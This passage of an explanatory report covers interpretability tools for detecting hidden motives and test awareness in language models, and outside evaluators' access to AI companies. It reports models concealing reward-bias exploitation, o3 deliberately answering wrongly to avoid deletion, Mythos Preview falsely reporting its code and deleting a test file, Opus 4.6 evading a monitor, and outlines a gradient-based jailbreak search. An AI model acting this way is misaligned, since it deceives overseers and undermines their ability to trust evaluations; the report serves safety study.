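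Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this indirectly. When they rewrote prompts to sound more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the measurement in the expected direction. These checks support comparisons between tests, but the 26% figure is still not an estimate of how strongly the model suspected anything. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model stated openly because the random tokens often fell outside the relevant sentences.

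### An automated audit with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained for an auditing game. Its training included invented documents about a fictional research paper, which claimed that the systems used to score the model's answers had 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

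Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other tools. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

With a success rate of 15%, most audits still failed, and some choices helped the new method. The researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had found signs of the motive. Natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that often named particular habits but did not mention the scoring systems. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed an earlier marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was justified because the old scheme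 undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparisons with earlier results less direct.

The auditor did much better when it could search the text from the model's first stage of training, where the invented documents were easy to find. With that access, the autoencoder gave no benefit. The auditor did worse when it could also search the later training data, because it spent most of its effort there. Access to training data can therefore be more useful than access to activations, but only if the auditor searches the right part.

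### When explanations are invented

Natural language autoencoders often produce explanations that contain false statements. For a short rhyme about a carrot, one explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. For a passage about Korean history, another named a historical source that was not in the passage. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

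Researchers can catch these errors by reading the original text, but they cannot check this way whether the model suspects a test or intends to deceive somebody. A verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to form hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means.

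One such check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the carrot rhyme, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references from a rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

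In another experiment, a system prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the edited versions to steer the model, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is stronger evidence than the mouse experiment that the explanation captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface, so an outsider who tried to replicate the finding would probably have failed.

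The method also requires a lot of compute. Each explanation uses about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would use about 5 million. Anthropic has released the training code and autoencoders for several open-weight models, so outsiders can study the method on those models.

### How faithful is the chain of thought?

Outsiders would need activations less if a model's reasoning text always described what led to its answer. Such a chain of thought is called faithful. Haiku's account of how it did addition was not faithful, but Haiku wrote it after answering. Reasoning written before an answer can help produce that answer, as the edits to o3 show.

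The reasoning a model writes out before answering can omit important influences on its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes an experiment in which they put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

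Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contains a hidden code. The researchers took 11,000 of the model's mathematical solutions and paraphrased the reasoning, which should remove information hidden in word choice or punctuation. They then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. Both copies performed about equally well on a set of competition problems, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. The test covered only mathematics and used a version of the model from before the end of training. It also examined only whether the reasoning was readable, not whether it left anything out.

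Another test asked models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a weaker model that monitored them. Opus 4.5 referred to the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. When the monitor could see Opus 4.6's reasoning, the model succeeded undetected in 18% of attempts, more than earlier models. The researchers had told it to avoid suspicion, so the result shows only what it can do on request.

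Some examples come from the training of Mythos Preview. In one, the model was instructed not to use macros (small automated scripts), but it used them and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention grading, but the verbalizer's output from its activations described an attempt to mislead a grader. Anthropic did not test whether these representations caused the behaviour. Anyone who compared the instruction with the code could have seen that the line was false, so the activations were needed only to investigate the motive.

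Training can make reasoning less faithful if it rewards text that looks good to a reader. Anthropic tried to avoid this for Opus 4.6, but a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. With Mythos Preview, a similar error affected about 8% of episodes. The error could have taught the model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, though nobody has shown that it explains the unstated awareness.

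Reasoning text has nonetheless revealed problems that answers alone would not have shown. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which a note warned o3 that models with high scores would be deleted. In its reasoning, o3 worked out the correct answers, and then it deliberately gave wrong ones. A tester who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 knew little chemistry. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no good method for deciding when and how far to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

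### Checking a probe for test awareness

Outsiders can test some of these methods on open-weight models. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. They trained a probe at each of the model's 80 layers on each of six sets of examples, for a total of 480 probes, and kept the best from each set. The probe they chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816 on their main benchmark, where guessing would give 0.5.

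A probe could achieve this by detecting something that merely accompanies tests. The researchers compared it with simpler classifiers:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| chosen probe | 0.816 |
| probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no" | 0.682 |
| number of special characters | 0.598 |
| length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| random direction | 0.517 |

Length and punctuation alone cannot explain the probe's score, but the probe may combine several such cues. The prompts it classified as tests tended to contain more formatting, and it misclassified some users' real mathematics questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems. The researchers also chose the best layer on the same benchmark they used to report the score, which tends to make a score higher than it would be on new data.

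In four sets of deception tests, the probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such evaluations already look artificial to models. The result shows that Llama represents differences between these prompts and ordinary ones, but not that this representation affects its behavior.

Anthropic found similar problems with its own tools. Its probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview was noisy, and its results matched the verbalizer's only weakly. In another transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it. The verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grading. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that its sparse autoencoder was too small. Anthropic may be right, but nobody has an independent record of the model's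 internal reasoning that could settle the disagreement.

Even when an interpretability tool detects something real, the obvious explanation can be wrong. In one audit, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a deliberate lie. But an attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that result more than on the tool's. The deception features became active only after it had written the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not planned to deceive the user but had registered afterward that its report was misleading.

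### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. Simple linear probes worked very well. Probes built from sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar messages, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

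The usual objection, which the team partly accepted, is that the comparison favors probes because the team already knew what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can point to a property nobody had thought of, such as the feature for fake or suspicious content that Anthropic found grew stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training. But sparse autoencoders did not help in the hidden-motive audit, which shows that they can also miss unfamiliar properties.

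That May, Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he doubted any current approach, including black-box testing, could give high confidence that a very capable system was not deceptive. Interpretability tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, so failing to find deception with them is weak evidence that there is none. He still thought the tools were worth using as one of several layers of protection.

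Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published a few weeks earlier, he set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. So far, the results from 2026 fit Nanda's description better. Anthropic has used its tools to find the cause of a fault and to detect awareness that transcripts did not show, but an audit that succeeds 15% of the time is not reliable enough to certify that a model has no hidden motive.

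Nanda's case for several layers of checks depends on how independent their errors are. Two checks that each miss 30% of deceptive models will together miss 9% if their errors are unrelated, but 30% if they fail on the same models. Natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders may have different weaknesses, since the first relies on what a model can put into words and the second on a fixed set of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools could detect it. How often these tools fail on the same commercial models is unknown.

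## What companies disclose and what outside evaluators may inspect

Most of the findings about Claude's activations come from Anthropic, and outsiders could check them only if the company gave them access. Companies decide separately what to publish about their models and who may inspect them. A company can describe a model's architecture without letting anyone read its activations, or release the weights while saying little about the training data.

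### What transparency scores count

The best-known survey of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about what a company has made public, and each yes earns one point.

The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after people start using their models. The drop since 2024 probably overstates how much companies' habits changed, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

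Companies get no credit for vague disclosures in Stanford CRFM's scoring. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI as saying that the data behind o3 and o4-mini came from public information on the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. That description would fit almost any commercial model, and OpenAI scored 0 on the indicator for disclosing how it acquires data.

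Only some indicators concern the model itself. In the first edition, these included its size, architecture and components, and whether outsiders could get black-box or full access. A company can earn the points for size and architecture with a few sentences in a technical report. Such a disclosure would have settled the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, but it would not show how Astra adds two numbers or whether it has a backdoor.

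A company can score high on transparency without letting outsiders inspect its model. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released the weights of major models, yet they scored below average in 2025. A researcher who wants to train a probe would still learn more from one of their models than from a closed model with excellent documentation.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) makes the standard argument for deeper access. It argues that auditors who can only query a model can show that a failure exists but struggle to find its cause, and cannot study parts of the system separately. White-box access allows stronger attacks, closer study of the model's mechanisms, and fine-tuning. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training code, data, documentation and the company's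 own test results.

Attacks show most clearly what an auditor gains from gradients. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether some odd string of 20 tokens would make a model ignore its safety training. The auditor starts with a random string and looks for one replacement token that makes the forbidden reply more likely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and no gradients, trying every replacement at every position takes 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million queries, and the auditor must repeat the search for each further replacement.

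With the weights, the auditor can run the model once, calculate the gradient at each position, and estimate the effect of every replacement:

estimated change = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers. If the old token's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1), a token with embedding (3, 1) has an estimated effect of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. A token with embedding (1, 2) has an estimated effect of 2 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, so the auditor can discard it without running the model on it. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so the auditor still has to test the few hundred best candidates. The method also works only if a partly correct input has some effect, so it would probably fail on a backdoor that responds only to one exact key.

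Fine-tuning a model helps evaluators tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. If a short round of training on a few worked examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. Outside-the-box access, meaning access to materials such as training data rather than to the model itself, can matter just as much. When Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, its activations suggested a cause, which Anthropic confirmed by searching the training data.

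In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, made more specific proposals, asking for access to activations, steerable endpoints, and parity between outside evaluators and a company's own testers. A steerable endpoint would accept a vector along with the prompt and add it to the model's activations at a chosen layer. The weights would stay on the company's servers, and the evaluator would receive only text. With this, an outsider could repeat the experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

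Apollo had a practical reason to ask, since Opus 4.6 recognised its tests so often that the results were inconclusive. Steering might have helped, but it would not have guaranteed an answer, because Anthropic's own attempts left the model with some awareness that it was being tested.

### Looking at training as well as the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint (the last copy of its weights saved during training), shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so harm may occur before outsiders test it. Second, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Third, the finished model may detect that it is being tested.

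Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack happened much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, and Apollo argues that testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

Apollo Research wants outside teams to carry out "training-run assessments". The teams could examine intermediate checkpoints, the training tasks, records of the model's attempts at them, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

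The extra checkpoints could help a tester judge whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat in ways a monitor misses. Suppose training penalises a model whenever the monitor catches it cheating, and by the end the monitor catches nothing. A tester who has only the final model and the same monitor could not tell which had happened. With earlier checkpoints, the tester could compare when the model stopped writing about cheating in its reasoning with when it stopped cheating. If the cheating disappeared from its reasoning well before it disappeared from its code, concealment would be the more likely explanation. This comparison needs no activations, but an ordinary customer could not make it, because companies do not sell access to partly trained models or their raw reasoning.

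### Why companies keep models closed

Theft is the most obvious danger. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole the weights of a closed model that size would have the whole product. They could remove its safeguards through further training, and the company could never recall the copy.

Competitors could also learn a great deal without stealing any weights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anyone who received the full set of activations for one token could also count the model's layers and read off its hidden dimension.

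Outside evaluation also takes up the time of company staff, who have to set up access, answer questions and supervise visitors. Longer evaluations let evaluators design and repeat their own tests, but they can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards made their methods inconsistent.

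Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors could work on site, on the company's machines, so that nothing leaves the building. They could also run white-box methods through a restricted interface that hides the weights. For example, an auditor could submit a probe, and the company's server would apply it to the model's activations and return only the score.

Such an interface would need limits, because the auditor chooses the probe's weights. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the rest would return the first activation exactly. If the model's hidden dimension were 8,192, an auditor could reconstruct a whole vector with 8,192 such probes. The company could prevent this by limiting the number of probes or approving each one, but by approving them it would learn what the auditor was looking for.

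These safeguards prevent the theft of weights better than they protect commercial secrets, because an evaluator who learns why a model improved so quickly will remember it after leaving. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send weights to an evaluator's own computers, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access on site, where the company's employees already do the same work.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both companies also sought significant control over publication, although Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators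 should publish key findings "without editorial control". One source said that the information a company most wants to protect may be what outsiders need to judge a model's risks.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside evaluation. Its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and treats internal and external evaluators separately.

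Companies that sign this chapter must give their own evaluation teams adequate access, time and computing resources. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The Code requires appropriate access for these evaluators but does not settle what that means in practice, so a company could argue that an ordinary programming interface is appropriate for most tests.

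The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Companies must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
- that version's chains of thought
- the version with the fewest safety measures, with its chains of thought where available

This is much more than customers get from the main commercial products, which show only summaries of a model's reasoning. But companies can provide it through an interface, so it does not include a right to read weights or activations.

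The AI Act gives regulators powers that evaluators invited by a company do not have. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a company that used none could comply by saying so. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

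SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law as signed gave outside evaluators a right to inspect a model's weights or activations.

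For now, contracts set most of the terms on which outsiders get access to American AI companies, but politicians may go further. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have had more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI has let selected groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it arranged external tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company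 and then a public one. The companies approved which non-public information the public report could include.

Evaluators in this position can publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI's effect on research and found inadequate support for its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR could make this criticism without inspecting any activations because it concerned Anthropic's argument.

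On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026, in Japanese) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

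If METR's access includes the team's interpretability tools, METR could examine activations and repeat some of the analyses in Anthropic's system cards. Access this broad should also give METR more control over the scope of its work, because it can follow a lead without negotiating for each resource. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions.

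METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

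METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended on them significantly. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. However, they cannot judge the missing evidence themselves, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

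The assessment also concerned the speed of Anthropic's research, not the inner workings of any one model. A similar report on a model's activations might need fewer redactions, since knowing that a model has a hidden motive would help a competitor less than knowing why a training method is faster. But it might need more if describing the evidence would reveal the model's architecture.

Another question about independence is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026)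 notes that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic also thinks that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, though an evaluator without shares may still want its contract renewed.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations, each covering its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and two of the evaluators have published accounts.

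| Assessor | Subject | What the assessor can examine | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | the public, in two reports |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | samples from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI and the public |
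| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | the public, and in full a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | model internals | mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose described work centres on reading a model's internals. The other three have access to checkpoints or unreleased models, which does not necessarily include access to weights. METR's terms refer to sampling from checkpoints, which means sending prompts and reading the replies. Transluce's published terms list raw reasoning and test records but not weights or activations, and OpenAI's description of the first stage of Apollo's work does not list activations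 either.

OpenAI and each assessor agree on the overall scope. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce, a nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access during its six weeks on site, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

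Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found a serious problem in that model, the board committee would read about it but the public would not. This gap is considerable because some of the risks that worry Apollo arise when companies use models internally before release.

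*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo may also publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo might be able to establish this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say in whether Apollo publishes facts that only OpenAI employees know.

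### Criticism of the OpenAI pilot

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the pilot far narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

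Tomek Korbak was more critical. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, and he had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not simply hired for a specific job, and that OpenAI was quietly backing out of its promise.

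OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports the critics on one point. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged, among other things, to work with outside evaluators. He does not think it meets Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four organisations are credible.

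Mowshowitz also observes that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work can still make models safer, and OpenAI's researchers are well placed to act on what Goodfire finds. But the part of the pilot that examines internals most closely is the least independent, because the team that will study activations reports mainly to the company. The teams that will write for the public rely mostly on outputs, reasoning text and records.

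### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the more general problem of making sure that admitting evaluators produces useful results. The planted-behaviour experiments give reason for concern, because the investigator in AuditBench had white-box tools and still missed most of the hidden behaviours in some groups of models. An outside evaluator with every tool Anthropic's researchers have could fail for the same reasons they do.

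Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Tests conducted inside a company are particularly hard to repeat. A second team could check a published experiment on Llama, but to check METR's work at Anthropic, it would need the same access and evidence.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluation around specific claims that the developer makes about its model and the evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo warns that such evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect decisions.

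Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this plan and will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

A claim of this kind makes it easier to see how much evidence an assessment provides. For the third claim, if Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use out of ten million and found no attempts, the rule of three would still allow for up to 10,000 sessions containing an attempt. Apollo could lower this bound by searching all the sessions with an automatic monitor, but the result would then depend on the fourth claim, that a monitor would recognise the attempt.

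Activations would help most with the fourth claim. Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness in Mythos Preview only because its researchers could read the activations. With transcripts alone, Apollo can look for actions that contradict a model's written reasoning, but it would have a harder time finding a model whose reasoning and actions both look innocent. An evaluator who finds nothing in OpenAI's transcripts would have to report that it could not rule out such a model, and Apollo can do so because it has the right to list the questions it could not assess.

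Even a thorough assessment covers only the models the evaluators examined, so customers would need something like FlashProve's proofs to know whether the findings apply to the product they use.

Transluce was due to begin its six weeks on site in early December 2026. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow this pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.
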